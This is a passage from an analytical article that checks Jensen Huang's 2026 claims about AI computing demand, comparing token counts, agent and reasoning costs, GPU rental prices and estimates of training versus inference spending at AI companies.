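Huang's factor does hold for some comparisons. In Zhu and colleagues' data, an average session, which can contain many requests, uses 12.9 million tokens. That is nearly 13,000 times as many as the illustrative chat reply, or about 590 times as many excluding cached input.

Luo and colleagues measured an agent that used an average of 2,989 kilojoules per SWE-bench task. The same server used 0.92 joules per token written when answering chat prompts in full batches. An average coding task thus took as much energy as 10,000 chat replies of about 325 tokens each. But the agent had the server to itself, even while its tools ran and the GPUs were nearly idle. A commercial provider would fill that time with other users' work.

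Nvidia has since published a much lower figure. Its blog post *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) cites OpenRouter data showing that agent workloads use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. If that figure counts each model call as a separate request, a whole task would use more. *Nvidia CEO Huang sends blunt new message on AI compute boom* (Star-Telegram, 2026) quotes Huang as saying later, in May, that agents had raised the computing needed by 1,000 per cent compared with generative AI. Taken literally, that is an 11-fold increase, but he may have meant 1,000-fold.

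The table compares the measurements. The three rows based on Zhu and colleagues use the 1,000-token chat reply from the worked example. The first two rows and the Phi-4 row count only tokens the model wrote.

| Comparison | Source | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on against off, MATH-500 | Luo and colleagues | 1.2 |
| Reasoning on against off, AIME | Luo and colleagues | 1.8 |
| Agent workload against simple chat request | Koparkar | 15 |
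| Phi-4-reasoning against Phi-4, basic mathematics | *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* | 16 |
| Coding-agent request against chat reply, without cached input | Zhu and colleagues | about 60 |
| SWE-bench problem against conversation about code | Bai and colleagues | 1,200 |
| Coding-agent request against chat reply, all tokens | Zhu and colleagues | about 1,400 |
| SWE-bench problem against single-turn code exercise | Bai and colleagues | 3,500 |
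| Coding-agent session against chat reply, all tokens | Zhu and colleagues | about 13,000 |

A 10,000-fold increase is not credible as an average over all use. If the 50-step agent in the worked example had replaced every chat reply in the world, average computation per task would have risen only 2,550-fold without caching and 100-fold with it. Even among coding-agent users, most requests take fewer than 50 steps. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median request needed one more step after the first model call, while the top 1 per cent needed at least 86.

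The supply of computing sets a second limit. Even if every data centre already had the hardware behind Huang's claim of a 350-fold gain in tokens per gigawatt, meeting his million-fold increase in demand would take nearly 2,900 times as much power. Demand can exceed supply, as Huang said it did, but tasks that nobody could run don't raise the average computation per completed task.

Huang's estimate may also count the same growth twice. If his separate 100-fold factor for usage counts calls to a model, an agent's 50 calls raise both that factor and the computation per task. A weaker version of the premise still holds, in which computation has grown by a factor of thousands for the most demanding tasks and by a much smaller amount, which nobody has measured, for the average task.

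### Savings and what happens to them

Much of the extra computation is avoidable. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied the setting that controls how much a model reasons. On tasks a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. They then started at the lowest level and moved up only when an answer failed a check. This approach solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. It requires a reliable check, which software tests can provide but many office tasks lack.

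Routing similarly saves energy by sending easy questions down a path that uses less computation. *EcoThink* (2026) reports average energy savings of 35 to 40 per cent from an adaptive system that does this. Smaller models and mixture-of-experts designs reduce the computation per token. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates that answers 15 times as long would take 13 times the energy, but that better models, software and hardware could together cut energy use 8- to 20-fold. A 20-fold cut would more than offset the increase.

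Cutting the number of tokens an agent uses can raise its cost. With reasoning switched off, one model in Sun and colleagues' study made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at the low reasoning setting, and cost 4.6 times as much. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38 per cent of the tool output raised the cost by 7 per cent, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information.

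A broader reply is that people will spend any savings on longer tasks. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning AI's demand for computing has no natural limit, so efficiency alone cannot contain it. This is plausible, since an agent can always test more cases or take on a larger project, whereas a chat ends when the user has an answer. It is less convincing for a fixed task. Wani and colleagues found sharply diminishing returns at high effort. Moving GPT-5.5 from the high to the extra-high setting added 0.3 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions. The reply therefore depends on users finding longer tasks that are worth paying for. Some users already run long tasks. In *CacheWise* (2026), Tiwari, Peter and colleagues recorded Claude Code sessions with a median length of 36 minutes, though that does not show that cheaper tokens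 were the reason.

### Why speed matters as well as volume

People read a chatbot's answer as it appears, so producing it much faster than they can read adds little value. But users don't need to read a model's intermediate tokens and have to wait for them to end. At 50 tokens per second, the 22,000-token reasoning answer takes more than seven minutes. It takes 55 seconds at 400 tokens per second and 22 seconds at 1,000. The 50-step agent would spend almost 17 minutes writing at 50 tokens per second. More chips working on other users' requests would not shorten the wait, because each step depends on the one before.

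Actual services are nearer the slow end. Zhu and colleagues measured median speeds of about 47 tokens per second for Claude and 34 for Codex, and an average request took 4.3 minutes. Huang made the waiting time part of his case at a question session on 17 March, where he said that agents finished in 30 minutes work that used to take a team a month (Noles, 2026, *The Most Important Thing Jensen Huang Said at GTC 2026*).

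Real-time use can raise demand for chips even when the number of tokens stays the same. Faster output needs more hardware per token because operators usually have to serve fewer users in each batch. In Luo and colleagues' tests, energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2 as the server went from one request per second to 16. Operators who keep batches small for speed give up part of that energy saving.

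Faster chips shorten only the part of the wait that the model causes. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that quicker model responses do not always speed up an agent, since it may be waiting for a tool. In Zhu and colleagues' data, tool calls longer than a minute made up 4 per cent of all calls but 85 per cent of the time spent on tools. Some work also has no one waiting for it. For example, an agent that tests software overnight can run in large, slow batches, as long as it finishes by morning.

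## Growth in AI use by March 2026

Huang's second premise is that people and companies use AI far more than they did two years earlier, by his estimate about 100 times as much. By 16 March 2026 several companies had published figures that help test this premise, but they had counted different things. Users, requests and tokens can grow at very different rates, because one person may send a single request a month and another a hundred a day, and a request may take 300 tokens or a million.

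### Users and tokens

Google published the fullest figures. In May 2025 it reported processing roughly 480 trillion tokens a month across its products, about 50 times the 9.7 trillion of a year earlier. Early in 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the Q4 earnings call that customers were sending and receiving more than 10 billion tokens a minute through Google's API, the interface that lets their own software call its models, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier. This narrower count comes to about 430 trillion tokens a month. The investor Tunguz compares that with about 8.3 trillion a month in December 2024 and gets a 52-fold rise in a year, although he mislabels the 430 trillion as an annualised figure.

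Tunguz cites more than 250 Microsoft customers that were on course to use over 1 trillion tokens each in a year. This implies at least 250 trillion tokens in total but gives no growth rate. Google had reported nearly 350 customers above 100 billion tokens each in December alone, a rate of 1.2 trillion a year, so the two companies had similar numbers of very large customers. Tunguz treats Microsoft's threshold as ten times higher than Google's, but this compares a yearly figure with a monthly one.

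OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the company's developer conference in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week and that OpenAI's API handled 6 billion tokens a minute. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, so its audience grew about eightfold in two years. Google's Gemini app grew from 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to more than 750 million by the time of Pichai's call.

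*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. a16z's announcement of the study, *The State of AI*, reports that OpenRouter served over 5 million developers and that its traffic had grown from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion. But it handled only about 8 trillion tokens a month, less than 2 per cent of the traffic on Google's API, and some of its growth may have come from developers who had previously bought access directly from the model companies. The study is therefore better evidence of what people do with models than of how much they use them in total.

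Growth has continued since the keynote. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) reported more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May. In *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, Rijo (2026) reported that API traffic had risen 40 per cent in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October.

| Google's measure | Known on 16 March 2026 | Growth to that point | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
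| Tokens a month, all products | 480 trillion (May 2025) | About 50-fold in a year | 3,200 trillion (May 2026) |
| API tokens a minute | 10 billion | 43% in a quarter | Nearly 32 billion (October 2026) |
| Gemini app, monthly users | 750 million | 88% since May 2025 | Over 1 billion (October 2026) |

The newest figure covers a single model. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon processed 100 trillion API tokens between its launch on 18 November and 4 December.

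### Coding agents and OpenClaw

Evidence on agents was much thinner, although Huang's argument depends on them more. Antigravity, Google's platform for programming with agents, had 1.5 million weekly users a little over two months after its launch. *The Great GPU Shortage*, which the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote around the time of the keynote, tracks how many code changes Claude Code submits each day. If the trend continued, the firm expected the agent to account for more than 20 per cent of all such changes by the end of 2026. A change can be one line or a thousand, so even an exact count would not show how much computing the agent used.

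SemiAnalysis added that nearly everyone in its own circle used Claude Code, while many Fortune 500 companies had hardly noticed it. If that is right, agents still had much more room to spread, but Huang and his audience were unusually heavy users. That may be why so many of them shared the "feeling" he described.

Google later reported that its internal developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion by 19 May, which is one measure of how fast agents can spread inside a company. Usage rose sixfold in about two months, and if it kept growing at that rate, it would rise 100-fold in roughly five months.

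Huang's example was OpenClaw, a free program by the developer Peter Steinberger. Users install it on a computer and connect it to a language model. It then works as a personal agent that can open files, use tools, send messages and start other agents. It can also run jobs on a schedule, so it may use tokens all day without anyone typing a request. In Nvidia's transcript, Huang calls it the most popular open-source project in history and says that in a few weeks it exceeded what Linux had done in 30 years.

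He did not name the measure, but he probably meant public interest of the kind that the code-sharing site GitHub records when users bookmark a project. He cannot have meant the number of machines running the software, because Linux runs on every Android phone and most of the world's servers. Bookmarking a project is free and uses no tokens. OpenClaw's popularity is good evidence that many people wanted a personal agent in early 2026, but it doesn't show how many ran one regularly or how much computing they used.

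### What token counts leave out

Token prices vary greatly. Faisal (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Neon Passes 100 Trillion Tokens in Two Weeks* that Gemini 4 Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. With the usual discount for cached input, prices range from $0.30 to $15 per million tokens.

A chat with equal amounts of input and output would cost $9 per million tokens at these prices. The mix of tokens that Zhu and colleagues recorded for coding agents, nearly all of it cached input, would cost about 47 cents per million. Prices are only a rough guide to computation, but a shift from chat to agents clearly raises the number of tokens much faster than the amount of computation.

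The computation needed per token also depends on model size. Llama 3 70B needs about five times as many operations per token as Mixtral 8x7B, but tokens from both count equally in published totals. Models that generate images and video add more tokens, and SemiAnalysis names media generation as a major source of demand in early 2026.

Google's total has another weakness as a measure of use, because it includes text nobody asked a model to write, such as AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. These had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. Google began showing them to all American searchers in May 2024, the month of the 9.7 trillion count, so they may explain much of the 50-fold increase over the following year. In May 2026 the API handled 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 820 trillion a month. If the 3.2 quadrillion includes that traffic, customers' software accounted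 for about a quarter of it. Google's developer tools added about 3 per cent, and most of the rest presumably came from Search, the Gemini app and other consumer products.

### Rental prices as evidence of scarcity

As evidence of scarcity, Huang said that spot prices for GPUs were "skyrocketing" and that even Ampere chips were getting more expensive to rent. Cloud companies rent out spot capacity at a changing price and can take it back at short notice. Customers can also rent on demand at a posted hourly rate, or sign contracts for months or years, which account for most of the money.

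Contract prices support his claim. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, found that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, the main Hopper chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Posted prices did not move in the same way. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the firm's combined H100 index staying at about $2.80 throughout those months. On-demand H100s cost between $2.20 and $3.00 until January and then sold out. Cloud companies seldom change their posted prices, so these can stay the same even when a shortage leaves nothing to rent.

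The evidence on spot prices is mixed for the weeks before the keynote. *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market* (2026), a vendor's blog post from 5 March, reports that H100 spot prices rose 15 per cent between November and January and that Amazon had raised one H200 list price by 15 per cent. The sharpest rise came later. Tunguz cites an index on which the spot price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. "Skyrocketing" describes April better than mid-March, although SemiAnalysis reported customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity on Amazon's cloud.

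Huang's claim about Ampere is harder to confirm. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to the price series of the data firm Silicon Data, shows that the price of the A100, the main Ampere chip, was flat between December 2025 and January 2026, while the H100's rose 10 per cent. *What Nvidia's CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Kress said in May that A100 rents had risen 15 per cent in 2026. That supports Huang's claim, but the figure comes from Nvidia. Sarı compiled posted prices from 52 providers in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* and found that prices for the A100 and both Hopper chips had stayed within a narrow range over the year to May.

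| Series | Chip | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | H100 | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% |
| Combined index (SemiAnalysis) | H100 | October 2025 to March 2026 | −1% |
| Spot (*Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*) | H100 | November 2025 to January 2026 | +15% |
| Silicon Data (*SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*) | A100 | December 2025 to January 2026 | Flat |
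| Nvidia's figure (Duprey) | A100 | 2026, as of May | +15% |
| Spot (Tunguz) | B200 | Early March to late April 2026 | +114% |

Huang could have made his point with a weaker claim about Ampere, because chips normally lose value as faster ones arrive. SemiAnalysis recalls that most observers had expected Hopper rents to fall steeply once Blackwell was widely available. None of these series shows Ampere or Hopper rents falling much in the months around the keynote. But a one-year H100 contract cost between $2.65 and $3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023, so the March price had recovered only part of an earlier fall.

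Rents can also rise because supply is short. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of memory were four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new installations. AI laboratories renewed contracts on old chips, and customers refused to give up on-demand machines they already had. Cloud companies bought early because they expected prices to rise further. All this would tighten the market even if AI use had stopped growing.

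Higher rental prices for older chips such as the H100 do not necessarily come from inference. SemiAnalysis says H100s can be the best value for training, while the newest 72-GPU racks suit inference on large models. The firm sells price data and helps laboratories find GPUs to rent, so it has some interest in an active market. Its account of a severe shortage is still credible, because sold-out capacity is hard to explain any other way.

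Since then, prices have risen most for new chips. Sarı puts the median on-demand price of the newest group at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 in October 2024. The median for the group that contains the A100 and H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60.

### Testing the 100-fold and million-fold figures

A service's user count cannot grow 100-fold in two years if it starts above about 80 million, because the world has only about 8 billion people. A 100-fold rise in requests is more plausible. In the year to May 2026, the Gemini app's users more than doubled and its daily requests rose more than sevenfold, so the average user sent about three times as many requests. Two years of growth at that rate would multiply daily requests by about 49. A service that started small could grow 100-fold, and coding agents started with so little use that almost any multiple is possible.

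Google's token total rose about 330-fold between May 2024 and May 2026. Because that total reflects both the number of requests and their length, its growth should be compared with Huang's million-fold product rather than with his factor for usage alone, which it easily exceeds. The growth is about 3,000 times smaller than the product. If the average Google request had also come to need 10,000 times as many tokens, the number of requests would have had to fall by 97 per cent.

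Google is only one company, and agents may have grown faster at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the supply of hardware limits all of them together. Even if Blackwell does 50 times as much work as Hopper for the same money, which is a generous assumption, a million-fold rise in work actually done would need 20,000 times as much spending on hardware. Nvidia's annual sales grew only about 3.5-fold over the two years, from $60.9 billion in fiscal 2024 to the $215.9 billion that Nvidia (2026) reported for fiscal 2026. Sales 20,000 times those of fiscal 2024 would be about $1.2 quadrillion, roughly ten times the world's annual output.

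Chips stay in use for years, so the installed stock is a fairer comparison than annual sales. If the stock at the start was worth just one year's sales, two more years of purchases made it about seven times as large. Treating even the old chips as 50 times as efficient gives a 350-fold increase in capacity. Even if operators gained another factor of ten by moving chips from training to inference or leaving them idle less often, the total increase would be 3,500-fold, nearly 300 times too small. Rival chips such as Google's add capacity, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

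The million-fold figure therefore cannot describe work that computers carried out. Huang said "demand", and he may have meant work that people would like done. The hardware objection does not apply to that reading, but if customers had wanted and been able to pay for thousands of times more computing than existed, they would have bid up H100 rental contracts by far more than 38 per cent. Most of the million-fold demand could exist only at prices much lower than anyone was charging.

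The million-fold figure can fit one kind of use. A company's programmers might have sent a chatbot a few short questions in early 2024. If they later replaced each question with an average session from Zhu and colleagues' data, which uses nearly 13,000 times as many tokens, and the number of sessions grew 77-fold as more programmers joined in, the company's token count would have risen a million-fold. Most of those tokens would be cached input, and the company's early use would have been a tiny part of all AI computing.

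Huang's forecast requires much less growth, with annual sales only a little over twice those of fiscal 2026. Traffic on Google's API has more than tripled since Pichai's call. But Google also cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78 per cent during 2025, so it could serve about four and a half times as much for the same money.

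## The division of computing between training and inference

Huang's third premise is that running models has overtaken training them as the largest use of AI computing. In NVIDIA's transcript of the keynote, he says of AI, "It's way past training," but gives no figure for the split at that point. Outsiders have estimated the split for a handful of companies, and their estimates depend heavily on what they count as training.

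### Four claims about the shift

People who speak of a shift to inference may mean any of these claims:

- **Growth.** The amount of inference is rising.
- **Operations.** Inference takes more arithmetic than training.
- **Spending.** AI companies pay more for the computing that serves users than for the computing that develops models.
- **Purchases.** Buyers want most of their new chips for inference.

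All four can be true while training grows. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If a company quadrupled its compute spending in a year and raised inference's share from one-third to two-thirds, its training budget would still double.

Few people dispute that inference is growing, given how fast token counts have risen. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI computing, summarises an informal estimate that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. But inference can grow without taking a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the amount of agent work that the world's AI chips could serve grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference for agents could therefore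 have more than quadrupled without taking any chips away from training.

### When inference overtakes a training run

For a single model with N parameters trained on D tokens, training takes about 6ND operations and processing T tokens for users takes about 2NT. Inference therefore uses more operations than training once T exceeds about 3D.

A model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. Inference then takes 200 billion operations per token, so it matches the computing used for training after 60 trillion tokens.

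A very popular model could pass the break-even point of 60 trillion tokens within days. Google's Gemini 4 Neon processed 100 trillion API tokens in its first 16 days, which is fast enough to reach 60 trillion in less than ten. But the formula counts only tokens that the model processes afresh. In the coding-agent records that Zhu and colleagues collected, such tokens made up less than 5 per cent of the total, and the rest came from the cache. With that mix, a model with Neon's API traffic would need about seven months to break even, not counting traffic from Google's own products.

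Seven months is a long time for a leading model to stay in heavy use. In *Anthropic's IPO*, an analysis of the company's share-offering documents, Lorica (2026) notes that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Customers who switch this quickly can leave a model before its inference has used as much computing as its training, and they also oblige the company to keep training new models.

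Two other large corrections have opposite effects. Decode leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, and if serving gets only a fifth as much useful arithmetic out of each chip as training does, serving the model takes as much chip time as training it did after 12 trillion tokens. But 6ND underestimates the computing used for training, because it leaves out post-training, small-scale experiments, failed runs and models that the company never releases.

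These omissions make up most of research budgets. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by Epoch AI a week after the keynote, compares three companies' research and development (R&D) spending on computing with the cost of their final training runs, the ones that produced released models. Final runs, including post-training, took 9.6 per cent of that spending at OpenAI and, among Chinese companies, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. If a final run accounts for a tenth of the R&D behind a model, the break-even point is ten times as far off.

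| Counted as training | Same useful arithmetic per chip | Serving gets a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 60 trillion tokens | 12 trillion tokens |
| All R&D, with the final run a tenth of it | 600 trillion tokens | 120 trillion tokens |

The lower row is a rough estimate because Denain and Wu measured spending rather than operations. They warn that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, with more waiting, debugging and failed jobs, so a dollar spent on research probably buys fewer operations.

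### What AI companies spend

OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows how much the balance between training and inference depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D computing, including about $500 million on final training runs, and $1.8 billion on inference. If training means only final runs, OpenAI was already "way past training" in 2024, because inference cost more than three times as much. Inference was only 26 per cent of the total when all R&D computing is included.

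Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the research figure. Inference's share would have been 23 per cent if it had assumed three years, so the assumption matters little. To estimate the cost of the final training run of GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, Epoch AI multiplied a range of cluster sizes (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by ranges of durations and hourly rental prices.

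An Epoch AI article on GPT-5 cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) mentions press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If both figures are right and the remainder was all spent on inference, inference accounted for about $7 billion, or 44 per cent.

Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The R&D figure comes from a December 2025 report in The Information on what Anthropic spent training its models. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40 per cent on $4.5 billion of revenue, treating all the direct costs of that revenue as inference. It calls the result somewhat speculative. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are firmer, because both companies published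 detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

Anthropic's filing for a share offering appeared in October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of this went to R&D and an estimated less than a third to serving Claude's customers.

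| Company and period | R&D computing | Inference | Inference share | Public by 16 March 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion (projected) | $7 billion (remainder) | 44% | In part |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Underlying figures, yes |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | Yes |
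| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | Yes |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | More than half of $8.9 billion | Less than a third | Below 33% | No |

None of these companies spent more on inference than on R&D in the cases above. Inference's share seems to have risen at OpenAI and fallen at Anthropic, although Anthropic's two figures come from different kinds of accounts. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, so people were evidently using Claude far more, and any fall in inference's share would reflect even faster growth in R&D spending.

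The accounts leave out a large amount of inference. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own products and pays for that computing itself, and cloud companies likewise sell access to Claude. Epoch AI's May article estimates that including this work would add roughly 25 per cent to each company's computing. Adding that to spending in 2025, the year before the keynote, and counting all of it as inference raises inference's share to about 52 per cent for Anthropic and 55 per cent for OpenAI, close to an even split. This wider count suits Nvidia's case better, because someone also had to buy the chips for that work.

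Spending also changes when prices do. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the entire first half of the year. Anthropic attributed its lower margin that quarter mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, so its computing use must have grown by less than its spending.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

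All these figures classify computing by purpose. Classifying it by type of operation gives a different split, because training now involves a great deal of inference.

In reinforcement learning, a model uses 2N operations to write each token of a practice answer, the same as it would for a customer, and another 6N to learn from that token. If it learns from every token, writing accounts for a quarter of the operations. Some methods discard many of the answers, and if the model learns from fewer than a third of the tokens, writing takes more operations than learning.

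In reinforcement learning, writing takes a larger share of chip time than of computation. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pretraining but less in reinforcement learning, which involves much more inference. If a chip reaches 5 per cent of its peak while writing and 25 per cent while learning, writing takes up 62.5 per cent of its time, even if the algorithm learns from every token.

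Synthetic data, text that one model writes for training another, raises the same difficulty. When a large model writes the text and a smaller one trains on it only once, generating the text takes more operations than training on it if the large model has more than three times as many active parameters. Denain and Wu count synthetic data as R&D, as companies normally would in their accounts.

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of R&D computing consists of running models, but one can calculate the share at which inference would account for half of all spending on computing. On Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025, that share is 17 per cent. It is 32 per cent for OpenAI in 2024 and at least 25 per cent for Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

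Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of computing as a public measure of what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic has published an estimate that AI-driven R&D took about 12 per cent of its AI R&D computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that figure covers only the agents themselves, and not the experiments they start, agents account for nearly half of the 25 per cent. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data could easily account for the rest. Anthropic may therefore have spent most of its computing budget on research while also spending most of it on running models.

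Each way of counting fits a different part of Huang's argument. Generating practice answers for reinforcement learning runs into the same memory limit as serving a customer, so the kind of operation matters for hardware designed for fast decode. His statement that "compute equals revenues" depends on what the computing is for, because no customer pays for a practice answer, and the company recovers its cost only if the finished model sells.

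### Smaller training runs and the demand for research

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Jared Kaplan (2026) writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 paper behind the 2N and 6N estimates. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the discussion site LessWrong, adds that Anthropic has since confirmed that the count includes post-training and reinforcement learning. A commenter pointed out in reply that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

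By Denain and Wu's method, a run of that size (10²⁶ operations) would cost roughly $225 million. This assumes about 112 million chip-hours on H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed, at $2 per chip-hour. Anthropic spent more than $4.4 billion on R&D computing in the first half of 2026, enough for about 20 such runs. Even a run consisting entirely of reinforcement learning at 5 per cent of peak speed would cost only about $1.1 billion. Unless the few largest models cost far more than the rest, Anthropic must have spent most of the money on something other than final runs.

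Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but he calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to test algorithms on models, and they discard many of the ideas they test. In 2025, OpenAI used less computing for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, while its projected R&D spending on computing rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. A small final run is therefore poor evidence that a company needs fewer chips for training. This is good news for Nvidia's sales, but it weakens the claim that AI has moved "past training".

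### Which use drives chip purchases

Kress told analysts in February 2024 that inference had accounted for about 40 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue over the previous year. Huang said that month that the estimate was probably too low, and pointed to recommendation systems, which run constantly on many large websites. In August 2024, Kress put the share at more than 40 per cent over four quarters. Nvidia can only estimate the share because customers can use the same GPU for both training and inference.

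At a constant 40 per cent of data-centre revenue, Nvidia's inference revenue would have risen from $19 billion in fiscal 2024 to $78 billion in fiscal 2026, because that revenue roughly quadrupled overall. Nvidia could therefore have reported rapid growth in inference without any shift in computing from training to inference.

If inference's share does rise, inference will account for most new purchases before it accounts for most of the chips in use. Suppose training occupies 60 of every 100 chips, and a year later the total has tripled and is split equally between the two uses. Training and inference then occupy 150 chips each. Inference has taken 110 of the 200 new chips, or 55 per cent, and training the other 90. This calculation assumes that each chip stays in the same use. If companies train on their newest chips and move the old ones to inference, growing demand for inference can still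 lead them to buy chips that they first use for training.

Laboratories are also only part of the market. Epoch AI's May article estimates that the five developers with the most computing (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 per cent. Google gives about half of its machine-learning capacity to its cloud business, and outside estimates from mid-2025 found that recommendation systems used about half of Meta's. Much of the work outside the laboratories is probably inference, but nobody has published a measured split.

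Two forecasts published before Huang spoke cover more of the market. Deloitte predicted in November 2025 that inference would make up about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. Gartner predicted in October 2025 that inference would account for 55 per cent of spending on rented AI infrastructure in 2026 and more than 65 per cent in 2029. Gartner's forecast covers a market of $37.5 billion, about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026.

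The laboratories' accounts make Deloitte's figure of two-thirds for inference look high. Suppose the five large developers use 45 per cent of the world's AI computing and devote a third of it to inference, which is about the highest share for Anthropic consistent with Downing's report. Everyone else would then have to devote 94 per cent of their computing to inference to bring the total to two-thirds. If the developers instead devote half of their computing to inference, as the wider count for 2025 suggests, the others would need to devote 80 per cent, which is possible for companies that mostly run recommendation systems and other people's models. A bare majority for inference would require only 64 per cent from the others in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

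## Cheaper tokens and spending on chips

Huang spent much of the keynote on how far Nvidia had cut the cost of a token. Lower token costs don't by themselves support a sales forecast, because a company that needs a fixed number of tokens can buy a tenth as many chips if each chip produces ten times as much. Cheaper tokens help Nvidia only if customers use so many more of them that their total spending on chips rises, or if something other than the number of tokens determines how many chips they buy. Huang argued mainly for the second possibility, with electricity as the limit.

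### The data centre as a token factory

Huang said data centres used to store files and are now factories that make tokens. Each factory has a fixed supply of power: "A one gigawatt factory will never become two." Its output therefore depends on how many tokens it makes per watt, and its revenue depends on that output and the token price.

Suppose an owner has filled a one-gigawatt site with Hopper chips and cannot get more power. The only way to produce many more tokens is to replace the chips with better ones. However cheap tokens have become, the owner has a reason to do this as long as the extra revenue covers the cost. Nvidia's sales then depend on how many gigawatts its customers have and how much they spend on chips per gigawatt.

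The argument works for companies that sell tokens and are short of power, but not for a bank that runs its own chips to process a fixed number of documents, because the bank can buy fewer chips if they are more efficient. The power limit is also less rigid than Huang's phrase suggests. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* estimates that up to 40 per cent of a large site's power can be lost before it reaches the processors, and that better power management could fit up to 30 per cent more GPUs into a 500-megawatt site.

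### The price tiers and the gigawatt example

Huang's chart plots throughput for a given amount of power against interactivity. He called it probably the most important chart for the future of AI factories. Each hardware generation has its own curve, which slopes down because operators give up one to get more of the other. Huang also treated interactivity as a measure of intelligence, since a faster system can run a larger model, take in more context or do more reasoning in the same time.

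He then divided the horizontal axis into price tiers. *Think in Context*, a commentary on the keynote, names the four tiers on the chart. *GTC 2026 Keynote* (2026), a set of notes on the slides, records the gains he claimed for each generation.

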